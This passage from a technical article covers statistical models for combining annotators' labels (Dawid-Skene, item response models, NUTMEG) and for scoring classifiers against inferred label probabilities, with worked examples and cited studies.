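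The probability also depends on how common each class is. If only a tenth of items were positive, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.48. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators choose a category that covers 20% of items. Given that frequency and the annotators' error rates, the probability that the two are right is 0.11.

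The alternation commonly starts from the majority vote. With a very large number of items from our three annotators, the first matches the vote 83% of the time and the others 76%, so their estimated accuracies start out nearly equal. When the weak pair outvotes the strong annotator, the first label step gives the strong one only a 33% chance of being right. The next four label steps raise this to 43%, 47%, 50% and 52%. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and here the estimated accuracies take hundreds of rounds to get close to the true values of 95% and 60%.

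A full matrix separates kinds of error that a single accuracy figure combines. Suppose five annotators each catch only 40% of abusive comments but wrongly flag only 2% of acceptable ones. If two of them flag a comment and three don't, the majority label is "acceptable". But each annotator is twenty times as likely to flag an abusive comment as an acceptable one. Given all five labels, the probability of abuse is 99% if the two classes are equally common and 91% if a tenth of comments are abusive. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an annotator who labels without looking at the item has identical rows in the matrix, so that person's labels cancel out of the formula. In a two-class task, an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the labels can be reversed.

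Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 English words, with about a thousand sentences for most words and up to 25 crowd labels per sentence. When one annotator chose the first dictionary sense of "help", it often indicated that the sixth was correct. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the inferred labels had a probability above 0.99, though trained students labelling the same words had reached an alpha below 0.5 on 20 of them. All the crowd labels for a sentence cost $0.33 together, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels. However, the probabilities depend on the independence assumption being right, and they had no known answers to check them against.

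### Adding the difficulty of items

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items in a class as equally hard. Item response models, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, let the chance of a correct answer depend on the question as well as the person. In the simplest one, annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

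where $\theta_i$ is the annotator's *ability* and $\beta_j$ is the item's *difficulty*. When the two are equal, the annotator is right half the time.

The two-parameter model adds the item's *discrimination*, $\alpha_j$, which sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An item with high discrimination separates good annotators from poor ones sharply. The three-parameter model adds *guessing*, $g_j$, a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer, however weak the annotator.

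*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) proposed GLAD, a model that multiplies an annotator's ability by a positive number $s_j$ that is larger for easier items. The difficulty of item $j$ is $1/s_j$. The table gives the chance that an annotator with an ability of 1 is right on an easy item ($\beta$ = −1, or $s$ = 2 for GLAD) and a hard one ($\beta$ = 2, or $s$ = 0.2). Discrimination is 2 in models that include it, and guessing is 0.5.

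| Model | Probability of a correct label | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | $\sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Two-parameter | $\sigma(\alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j))$ | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Three-parameter | $g_j + (1-g_j)\,\sigma(\alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j))$ | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| GLAD | $\sigma(\theta_i s_j)$ | 0.88 | 0.55 |

In the first two models, nearly everyone mislabels a hard enough item. With two classes, this describes a misleading item, such as a sarcastic comment. In GLAD, annotators are as likely to be right as wrong about a very hard item, which better describes a blurred photograph. GLAD cannot represent an item that misleads competent annotators.

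A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows why difficulty can change the inferred labels. Fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy enough for everyone to get right. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Voting got 11.2% of the labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but these error rates make sense only if most annotators were bad, since a majority vote among mostly good annotators would almost never be wrong.

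Across all the images, the good annotators were right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%. With these averages, the Dawid-Skene formula gives a good annotator's label about as much weight as three bad annotators' labels. On the hard images, where the choice of weights matters, a good annotator's label should weigh as much as about eighteen bad annotators' labels. GLAD separates easy images from hard ones, so the bad annotators' success on easy images no longer inflates their influence on hard ones.

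### When nobody has the answer key

When an item response model is fitted to exam results, the correct answers are already known. With annotations, the model has to infer the correct labels along with the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties, so more than one explanation can fit the same data.

The agreement rates at the start of this section fit accuracies of 95%, 60% and 60%, but they fit 5%, 40% and 40% equally well, because the equation gives only the square of $2q_1-1$. The two solutions infer opposite labels for every item. The one- and two-parameter models have the same symmetry, because swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probability of each observed label unchanged. Collecting more data doesn't help, since both solutions fit any data equally well.

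People who use these models therefore have to build in the assumption that most annotators are trying to answer correctly. Whitehill and colleagues give each annotator's ability a prior distribution centred on 1, which makes negative abilities possible but less likely. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule out the second solution by requiring every annotator to be more likely to say "positive" on a positive item than on a negative one. They warn against this restriction when some annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

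In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues instead start the fitting from the majority vote. An annotator's starting ability ranges from −1, for one who never matches the vote, to 1, for one who always does. The researchers argue that the fitting would probably reach the reversed solution only if more than half the labels were wrong, and such data would be useless anyway. If a team knows the correct labels of some items, GLAD lets it fix them in advance, which also helps in estimating everything else.

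The same ambiguity affects single items on a smaller scale. If four out of five annotators call a comment acceptable, it may be an easy acceptable comment or an abusive one that most people misjudge. The second explanation fits the labels better only if the dissenter is much more able than the others. If all five are equally able, the choice depends on the prior for difficulty, which normally makes extreme values unlikely and so favours the majority.

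Priors also fix the scale for ability and difficulty. In the one-parameter model, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so without priors only the differences between these values are meaningful.

### Tests against known answers

Simulations tend to show large gains over voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item, and Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the correct labels than voting did. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators. It rose to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, because two positive votes out of five can then be strong evidence. But the simulated annotators erred independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes.

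Han and colleagues tested whether such models describe real labels. They used about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had all checked for early decay, and about 3,000 sentence pairs that nearly 200 crowd workers had labelled for entailment. They fitted 18 models, generated artificial datasets from each, and checked whether these resembled the real data in the number of positive labels per annotator and per item.

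On the X-rays, Dawid-Skene reproduced the dentists' individual habits but not the votes on each item. Fewer than one in a thousand of the datasets it simulated had votes per item as extreme as the real ones. Han and colleagues report that real annotators agree more than the model predicts, as one would expect if many items are easy. The three models they count as passing all include item difficulty and give each annotator separate abilities for positive and negative items. Only the simplest, which omits discrimination and guessing, passed both checks comfortably. However, a good fit doesn't establish that the inferred labels are right, and the study had no correct labels to compare them with.

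Wullschleger and colleagues did have them. They took six datasets with crowd labels and separate expert-confirmed answers, inferred labels from the crowd labels alone, and measured how well these matched the answers. One version of their item response model adds a Dawid-Skene matrix to allow for classes that are easy to confuse. The scores below are F1, averaged over classes in proportion to their size:

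| Dataset | Classes | Labels per item | Vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | One-parameter | One-parameter with confusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of look-alike animals | 15 | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.846 |
| Music by genre | 10 | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.786 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| Entailment | 2 | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
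| CIFAR10H (small photographs) | 10 | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR10N (small photographs) | 10 | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

The models beat voting on the first three datasets by between one and ten points. The gain was largest on the music data, where the vote was right on 70% of clips and the average annotator was right on 73%. That average counts each annotator equally, however many clips they labelled, so the vote probably did worse because some of the most active annotators were among the least accurate. MACE did best on this dataset (0.798), an older model in which an annotator either gives the correct label or picks one out of habit, regardless of the item.

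Voting did as well, or nearly as well, on the other three datasets. On the one with 51 labels per photograph, voting was already right more than 99% of the time. On the entailment pairs, the gains were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. On CIFAR10N, with only three labels per photograph, Dawid-Skene was slightly worse than voting, and the best model beat voting by about a third of a point.

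A version of the item response model performed best on four of the six datasets, but Wullschleger and colleagues note that the margins over the next-best method were small. On the animal photographs, for example, most of the gain came from allowing for confusable species, which Dawid-Skene already does. Including difficulty seems to matter more for describing how people label than for deciding which label is correct. Difficulty is also harder to estimate than ability. On five of the six datasets, abilities inferred without the correct answers correlated strongly with abilities estimated using them. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination were less reliable, and estimates of guessing were the least reliable.

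The models help more when the annotators are worse. When Wullschleger and colleagues took the animal photographs and replaced the labels from up to half of the annotators with random ones, the models' lead over the vote widened. Dawid-Skene did better than the item response models when few annotators were random, but worse when many were.

An earlier test of GLAD used 160 photographs of smiles, which crowd workers labeled as genuine or social. GLAD's inferred labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. The difference is only ten photographs, and labeling every smile social would have matched the experts on 64%.

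### Too few labels and shared mistakes

Dawid-Skene probably did worse than the vote on CIFAR10N because each annotator labelled only about 200 photographs, or roughly 20 per class, while a confusion matrix for ten classes has 90 free numbers to estimate. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) included data from an online game about what phrases in a text refer to. Half of the 294 players had labelled 13 items or fewer, while one had labelled 3,395.

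Small samples do more harm here than in a vote. If an annotator has seen four abusive comments and flagged all of them, the simplest estimate of that person's matrix gives a zero probability of missing abuse. Any comment the annotator calls acceptable then has zero probability of being abusive, even if twenty other people flagged it. Passonneau and Carpenter prevent this by adding a small fraction to every count. Adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss would lower the annotator's estimated detection rate from 100% to 83%.

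Paun and colleagues also tested a hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene, which estimates an average annotator and pulls each person's matrix towards it. The pull is strong for someone who gave four labels and weak for someone who gave three thousand. The team found that models with a separate profile for each annotator generally did better than those without, but could overfit if nothing tied the profiles together.

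All of these models need items that several people have labelled, so they can't be fitted to the single labels that Dorner and Hardt recommend for ranking classifiers.

Shared mistakes can also distort the models' estimates. For example, one annotator might work alone and be right 80% of the time, while two others are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because both accept whatever a language model suggests. Each of the pair would agree with the first annotator on 56% of items. The formula at the start of this section would then give the pair an accuracy of 100% and the independent annotator an accuracy of 56%. Voting would also choose the pair's answer every time, but it wouldn't assign them an accuracy of 100%.

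Misleading items have a similar effect even if nobody copies. In the earlier test set, where a fifth of the items are misleading, the annotators' true accuracy is 80%, but Dawid-Skene would estimate it at about 92% because it would take the popular answer to the misleading items as correct. If four out of five annotators gave the same wrong answer to one of these items, the model would assign that answer a probability of 99.9%. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a real case, a collection of texts in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same hard ones.

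Adding item difficulty to a model helps only if the more able annotators label the misleading items correctly. Checks like those of Han and colleagues can show that a model predicts too little agreement, but they can't identify which of the agreed labels are wrong.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene for combining labels from several language models when they label the same items and seem to have different biases. Language models can share errors, so a high label probability based on their labels is less trustworthy than an equally high one based on labels from people who worked separately.

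### Groups with different correct labels

The models described so far also assume that each item has one correct label for everyone. If a minority of annotators has a different but consistent idea of what counts as offensive, the fitted model will assign them a high error rate and give their labels less weight. Wullschleger and colleagues acknowledge this risk for people with "valid, but non-majority views".

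NUTMEG, the model that Ivey and colleagues developed, gives each item a separate correct label for each group of annotators. It builds on MACE. If annotator $i$ belongs to group $g$ and the correct label of item $j$ for that group is $T_{jg}$, the annotator gives the label $l$ with probability

$$P(y_{ij}=l) = t_i\,\mathbf{1}[l = T_{jg}] + (1-t_i)\,h_i(l)$$

Here $t_i$ is the annotator's competence, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ describes which labels the annotator tends to pick when not paying attention to the item. The model treats an annotator's disagreement with their own group as error, but not disagreement between groups.

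Suppose four people from one group call an email polite and one person from another group calls it rude. A model with a single truth would treat the "rude" label as a probable mistake. If the fifth person has a competence of 0.9 and otherwise picks at random between the two labels, NUTMEG uses that one label to assign a high probability, 95%, to the email being rude by the second group's standard.

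Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups differed on more items, voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE remained accurate about the majority's labels but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. NUTMEG recovered both, though less accurately for the minority. Its estimates of the annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But when the groups rarely differed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, since one or two stray labels can look like a group's opinion.

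The smaller the minority group, the more labels each item needs. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels, but at 10%, it would have taken more than 15. If annotators are assigned at random, about 59% of items with five labels would have none from a group that makes up 10% of them, so recruiting more members of the group is a better use of money than collecting more labels from everyone.

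The evidence from real data is mixed. Ivey and colleagues took ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouped the annotators by gender, age, race or education, and trained classifiers to predict how each group would label a text. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference. After reading the texts, Ivey and colleagues concluded that people's reactions were highly subjective but didn't vary systematically between these groups. For example, some annotators minded swearing in a friendly remark and others didn't. NUTMEG treats such personal differences as error, just as a model with a single truth does.

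## Scoring a classifier against inferred label probabilities

If a team keeps only the most probable label from a label model, a comment that is abusive with probability 0.62 counts as much as one with probability 0.98. Scoring the classifier against the probabilities preserves that difference.

### Expected accuracy

Suppose the classifier gives item $j$ the label $c_j$, and the label model gives that label the probability $p_j(c_j)$. The classifier's *expected accuracy* over $n$ items is the average of these probabilities:

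$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(c_j) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_k\, p_j(k)$$

The right-hand side is the highest attainable value, which a classifier reaches by always giving the most probable label.

In the example below, three annotators label five comments. They are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two classes are equally common.

| Comment | Labels from the 90%, 70% and 70% annotators | Vote | Probability of "abusive" | Most probable label | Classifier | Probability of the classifier's answer |
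|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abusive, abusive, abusive | abusive | 0.98 | abusive | abusive | 0.98 |
| 2 | abusive, acceptable, acceptable | acceptable | 0.62 | abusive | abusive | 0.62 |
| 3 | acceptable, abusive, abusive | abusive | 0.38 | acceptable | acceptable | 0.62 |
| 4 | acceptable, abusive, acceptable | acceptable | 0.10 | acceptable | acceptable | 0.90 |
| 5 | acceptable, acceptable, acceptable | acceptable | 0.02 | acceptable | abusive | 0.02 |

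The classifier scores 40% against the vote and 80% against the most probable labels. Its expected accuracy is 63%, out of a maximum of 82%. The first two scores differ because of comments 2 and 3, where the best annotator disagrees with the other two. Under the model, the best annotator's label is the more probable one for both comments, but its probability is only 0.62, so the classifier gets 0.62 for each comment instead of 0 or 1.

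When two classifiers disagree on a two-class item, the one that gives the more probable label scores $2p-1$ more than the other, where $p$ is that label's probability. This difference is 0.96 for comment 1 but about 0.25 for comment 2, so items with uncertain labels have little influence on a ranking. By the square-root argument used earlier for votes, an item scored this way is as informative as about 1.28 items scored against a vote of the same three annotators, if the classifiers' errors are independent of the annotators'.

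Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, give evidence that scores on doubtful items poorly distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. They scored three radiologists and several AI models against the majority vote of five other radiologists. On whether a chest X-ray showed a medical device, the three radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 where the five had agreed unanimously, more than 22 points above Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. Where the five had split three to two, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below the models'. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. (They use "expected accuracy" differently, to mean an expert's chance of matching the majority label.)

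### A perfect classifier doesn't reach the maximum

Expected accuracy can be a poor estimate of true accuracy, even when the label model is right. With a large number of comments labelled by the same three annotators, a perfect classifier would get these scores:

| Scored against | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| Vote | 87% |
| Most probable labels | 90% |
| Label probabilities (expected accuracy) | 85% |

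A classifier reaches the maximum expected accuracy of 90% by copying the most probable labels, a tenth of which are wrong. Comments like the second in the example are abusive 62% of the time. A perfect classifier correctly labels the other 38% as acceptable but scores only 0.38 on each of them.

The label probabilities depend only on the annotators' labels. Using them to score a classifier assumes that its answers contain no information about the correct label beyond what the annotators' labels provide. That is roughly true of a classifier that imitates the annotators, but not of one whose answers reflect information the annotators lacked. Expected accuracy is therefore better suited to comparing classifiers than to estimating how often one of them is right.

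### Drawing whole sets of labels

A single expected accuracy doesn't show how much the score would change if the uncertain labels turned out one way or the other. A team can find out by simulation:

1. Draw one set of class frequencies and annotator error rates from the label model's posterior distribution.
2. Given those values, draw a label for every item.
3. Calculate the classifier's accuracy against these labels.
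4. Repeat, say, 1,000 times, and report the average and the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The average score across draws is the expected accuracy. In the five-comment example, with the annotators' error rates treated as known, the classifier scores 60% in about 45% of draws, 80% in 34% and 40% in 18%. Step 1 matters because the error rates are estimates. If the model overestimates the accuracy of an annotator who labelled hundreds of items, all of those labels are less certain than they seem, and drawing each item separately from its final probability would not account for this.

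Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, used 1,000 draws to score four classifiers that identify skin conditions from photographs, with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist had given a ranked list of likely conditions for each case. A classifier could name three conditions and was counted as right if they included the one ranked first in the draw. A classifier's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between its best and worst draws. In at least a quarter of the cases, the top-ranked condition was significantly uncertain. Scoring against a single fixed answer per case, as earlier work had done, usually made the classifiers look better.

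This range covers only uncertainty about the labels. The choice of test items adds sampling error, which a team can include by resampling the items in each round. Neither step keeps the method from underestimating the accuracy of well-informed classifiers. With 1,000 comments from the earlier example and known error rates, the draws would give a perfect classifier an accuracy between about 83% and 86%.

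### Precision, recall and stated probabilities

Precision and recall can be estimated from the same probabilities. If $p_j$ is the probability that comment $j$ is abusive, each flagged comment adds $p_j$ to the expected number of true detections and $1-p_j$ to the expected number of false alarms. Each unflagged comment adds $p_j$ to the expected number of misses. In the example, the classifier flags comments 1, 2 and 5, whose probabilities sum to 1.62. The probabilities of all five comments sum to 2.10. The classifier's estimated precision is therefore 1.62/3 = 0.54, and its estimated recall is 1.62/2.10 = 0.77. Scored against the vote, they would be 0.33 and 0.50.

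When a class is rare, small probabilities add up just as label errors do. If 950 acceptable comments are each assigned a 2% probability of being abusive, and the classifier passes them all, they add 19 expected misses. Measured recall therefore depends heavily on whether that probability should be 2% or 0.2%.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, extend the idea to measures of how well a classifier ranks items. The usual area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one. Their version includes every pair of items and weights it by the probability that the higher-scoring item is positive and the other negative. They compared four image-recognition networks on nine medical tasks, and switching to the weighted measures often changed which network was best. For collapsed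 lungs in one set of chest X-rays, the $R^2$ between the ordinary and weighted areas was only 0.47, though this is a rough figure based on four networks. When they resampled the annotations, rankings based on the weighted measures were more stable.

For most of these tasks, Lionetti and colleagues used the average of the experts' ratings as the probability, which differs from the probability that a label is correct. If 60 of 100 annotators call a comment abusive, the share is 0.6. But if each annotator is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the probability that "abusive" is correct is almost 1. This calculation assumes that each comment has one correct label and that the 40 dissenters are mistaken, whereas the share describes the opinions of a population.

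Some classifiers state a probability instead of a plain answer. A *proper scoring rule* is a measure on which a classifier does best, on average, by stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, which for two classes is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. If the classifier states $s$ and the label probability is $p$, the expected score is

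$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

No classifier can reduce the second term. On comment 2, a predicted probability of 0.62 gives an expected score of 0.23, and 0.99 gives 0.37. Scored against the most probable label alone, the overconfident prediction would do better, with 0.00 against 0.14. Like expected accuracy, this score also penalises a classifier whose high confidence is justified.

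Adjusting a classifier's confidence to fit voted labels can leave it far too confident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* tested this on photographs of skin lesions, each labeled by nine simulated dermatologists. The 2026 paper reports that one network had an average calibration error of 18.7% after a standard adjustment. A modified version, which also used only voted labels, reduced that error to 9.3%, but it reduced a second network's error only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

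### The classifier as one more annotator

If the classifier has information of its own, a team can enter the classifier's answers into the label model as those of another annotator. The Dawid-Skene model then estimates a confusion matrix $C$ for the classifier. The classifier's accuracy is the sum over classes of $\pi_k C(k,k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ and $C(k,k)$ is the classifier's rate of correct answers on that class.

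This solves the perfect classifier's problem. It agrees with the 90% annotator on 90% of comments and with one of the 70% annotators on 70%, while those two annotators agree with each other on 66%. The formula for three annotators gives

$$(2A-1)^2 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.32} = 1$$

so the estimated accuracy is 100%, where expected accuracy was 85%.

The result depends on the classifier's errors being independent of the annotators' errors. Adding several classifiers trained on the same data is especially risky because the model can assign high probability to a wrong label when they agree on it. A similar problem arises with *CROWDLAB* (2022), which combines annotators' labels with a classifier's predicted probabilities to infer better labels. These labels may be useful for cleaning a dataset, but they are a poor standard for scoring the classifier that helped produce them.

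Medical statisticians have long used this approach to assess diagnostic tests when they have no *gold standard*, a test known to be always right. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do it with only two tests. Two yes-or-no tests applied to one population produce a two-by-two table, which contains three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence of the disease and two error rates for each test. A second population with a different prevalence supplies three more numbers and adds only one unknown, so there are now six of each. A team with a classifier and one annotator could use comments from two forums with different amounts of abuse, if it assumed that the classifier's error rates were the same on both forums and that the annotator's were too.

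An estimate can be imprecise even when there are enough equations to solve for it. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, with the judge and the jury as the two "tests" of guilt. Juries were estimated to have acquitted 19% of guilty defendants. Judges were estimated to convict none of the innocent ones, but the standard error of that estimate was 40 percentage points. It is also unclear what "guilty" means in the model, since a defendant may have committed the crime without the evidence proving it.

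### When the tests err together

Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, worked out how a model of three tests turns their agreement into error rates, and concluded that the estimates have no basis if the tests don't err independently. Their data included 666 people who had taken three hearing tests and whose hearing was also known from a gold standard. Spencer compares the model's estimates with the error rates measured against that standard:

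| Hearing test | False alarms, model | False alarms, measured | Misses, model | Misses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model makes every test look much better than it is. Spencer explains that, under widely applicable conditions, such models in effect split the cases to minimize the tests' error rates.

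He also describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three different questions about failing grades. A model that used only their answers estimated that 2% of those with a D or an F had not admitted it when asked directly. The university's records showed that the actual figure was 26%. People who hid a bad grade on one question presumably hid it on the others too, and the model treated their consistent denials as true.

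Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that modelling the dependence between tests can still give biased estimates of error rates and prevalence if the model assumes the wrong form of dependence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right, because different forms can produce nearly the same data. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that ten tests or fewer are typically not enough to tell two common forms apart. Few annotation projects collect more than ten labels per item.

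One practical remedy is to obtain the correct answer for some items. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up study that having a gold standard for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. An annotation team could check a random sample of items against better evidence.

A team without such a sample can at least fit more than one model. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* did this for four algorithms for detecting pneumonia in patients' records. It first assumed that their errors were independent, then allowed for dependence between pairs, such as the algorithm based on codes and the one based on radiology. If the estimated accuracies change a lot between models, agreement among the algorithms isn't enough to determine them.

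### Positions on a scale

For the many concepts that come in degrees, the target can be an item's estimated position on a continuous scale. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. About 11,000 crowd workers answered questions about components of hate speech, such as insults, dehumanisation and violence, in 50,000 social-media comments. An item response model combined the answers into a scale from supportive speech to hate speech.

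For a yes-or-no question, a model of this type gives the probability that annotator $i$ says "yes" about comment $j$ as

$$\sigma(\theta_j - \delta - \ell_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the comment's position, $\delta$ is how extreme a comment has to be before people say "yes" to this question, and $\ell_i$ is the annotator's leniency. Suppose three quarters of the people who saw each of two comments found it insulting, but the first comment went to a large lenient group ($\ell$ = 1) and the second to a large strict group ($\ell$ = −1). If $\delta$ is 0, their positions are 2.1 and 0.1. Annotators of average strictness would call the first insulting 89% of the time and the second 52% of the time, but a vote or a simple average would treat the two comments the same.

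V-Dem, a project that measures democracy around the world, faces a similar problem with its expert ratings of countries. Most experts know only a few countries well, and they may set different thresholds between "somewhat free" and "mostly free". V-Dem's model estimates each expert's thresholds and reliability along with the countries' positions. Experts who rate several countries, or the same short descriptions of invented countries, help put all the ratings on a common scale.

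A classifier's output can be compared with these positions by correlation or squared error. If item $j$ has estimated position $\hat\theta_j$ with posterior variance $v_j$, and the classifier outputs $s_j$, the expected squared error is $(s_j-\hat\theta_j)^2 + v_j$. The scale's unit depends on how the model was set up, so squared errors from different models aren't directly comparable.

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested several AI models against expert ratings of texts and countries. On 945 tweets about Supreme Court decisions, scores from JEV, a commercial model, correlated at 0.74 with the average of three experts' ratings, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.66 for an older sentiment classifier. A plain average is less of a problem if the same three experts rate every tweet, because a strict expert then lowers all the averages equally, which doesn't change the correlation.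 Adjusting for strictness matters more when different people rate different items.

Denney and DiGiuseppe also asked the models to reproduce V-Dem's expert ratings on 53 indicators for 171 countries, given only the country's name. JEV came closer than the four other models. But V-Dem publishes its data, so the ratings may have been in a model's training data, and a close match doesn't show that the model can rate countries on its own.

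### Better than a vote?

Probabilities from a good label model correct for differences in annotators' reliability. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that majority votes were wrong on 35%, 21% and 10% of the items in three crowdsourced datasets, and that models of annotator reliability did much better on all three. The probabilities also distinguish items decided by a bare majority from items on which the annotators all agreed.

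Inferred label probabilities don't correct errors that most annotators share. If Dawid-Skene assigns a probability of 99.9% to the wrong label for a misleading comment, as in the earlier example, a classifier that labels the comment correctly scores 0 against the vote and 0.001 against the probabilities. Posterior draws would make matters worse, because nearly all of them would repeat the mistake and the reported range would be narrow despite the error.

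The score also depends on the choice of label model. In the study by Stutz and colleagues, one photograph could have shown a melanoma or a harmless growth of blood vessels, and one classifier's three guesses left out melanoma. The classifier scored 0.70 on this case under one statistical model of the dermatologists' rankings and 0.52 under another. The researchers also could not reliably estimate how far to trust the dermatologists, so they tried a range of trust levels, and the classifiers' measured accuracy changed by several percentage points.

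Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, scored the same classifiers against a vote and two sets of probabilities. The classifiers looked for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, and three to six annotators had labelled each test comment. The simpler set of probabilities treats all annotators alike. If $k$ of $m$ annotators call a comment hostile, its probability is $(k+1)/(m+2)$. The other set comes from Dawid-Skene. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, for classifiers built on one of the four language models they tried:

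| Source of the training labels | Vote | Simple probabilities | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (3,800 comments) | 0.735 | 0.614 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 (about 25,000) | 0.759 | 0.628 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3.5 (about 25,000) | 0.724 | 0.623 | 0.737 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the choice of target didn't change the overall pattern. That is true for GPT-5.2, whose labels gave better classifiers than people's labels on three of the four language models, whichever the target. But in this table, the classifier trained on Qwen's labels scores lower against the vote than the one trained on people's labels, and higher against both sets of probabilities. The differences are only about a point, so this may be chance.

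The low scores in the middle column come mostly from the formula. When three annotators all call a comment acceptable, the formula still gives a 20% probability that it is hostile, so a hundred such comments add 20 expected misses. Even if the annotators had never disagreed, no classifier could have had an expected accuracy above about 82%. A specialist who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with 96% of the unanimous ones, which suggests that 20% is too high. Publishing the maximum expected accuracy next to the score would let readers see how much of a low score is due to the formula.

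To choose between models, a team can check how well each one predicts labels left out when fitting it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) does this for the dental X-rays and entailment pairs described earlier. On both, the best predictions came from the two-parameter item response model with separate abilities for positive and negative items. This is a good reason to prefer it to Dawid-Skene for those datasets, although a model can predict the annotators' labels well and still be wrong about the true labels.

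## Scoring against individual annotators when there is no single correct label

Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong, though most of the methods described so far treat disagreement as a sign of error. If 60% of readers find a joke funny, the other 40% haven't made a mistake, and a filter that shows everyone the joke will disappoint them. A majority vote records only that the joke is funny, but the filter's developers need to know how many people would agree with the filter's decision.

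Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, propose keeping every annotator's label when training and testing classifiers. They call this strong perspectivism, as opposed to weak perspectivism, which collects several labels per item but still merges them. One of their arguments is that a majority vote may represent few of the annotators well. In one study of emotion recognition, annotators agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In another study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority on more than 89% of the images.

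Disagreement alone doesn't show that a task has no correct answers. People can reasonably see different emotions in a face, but if two radiologists give conflicting diagnoses for the same patient, at least one is wrong.

### Two questions about the task

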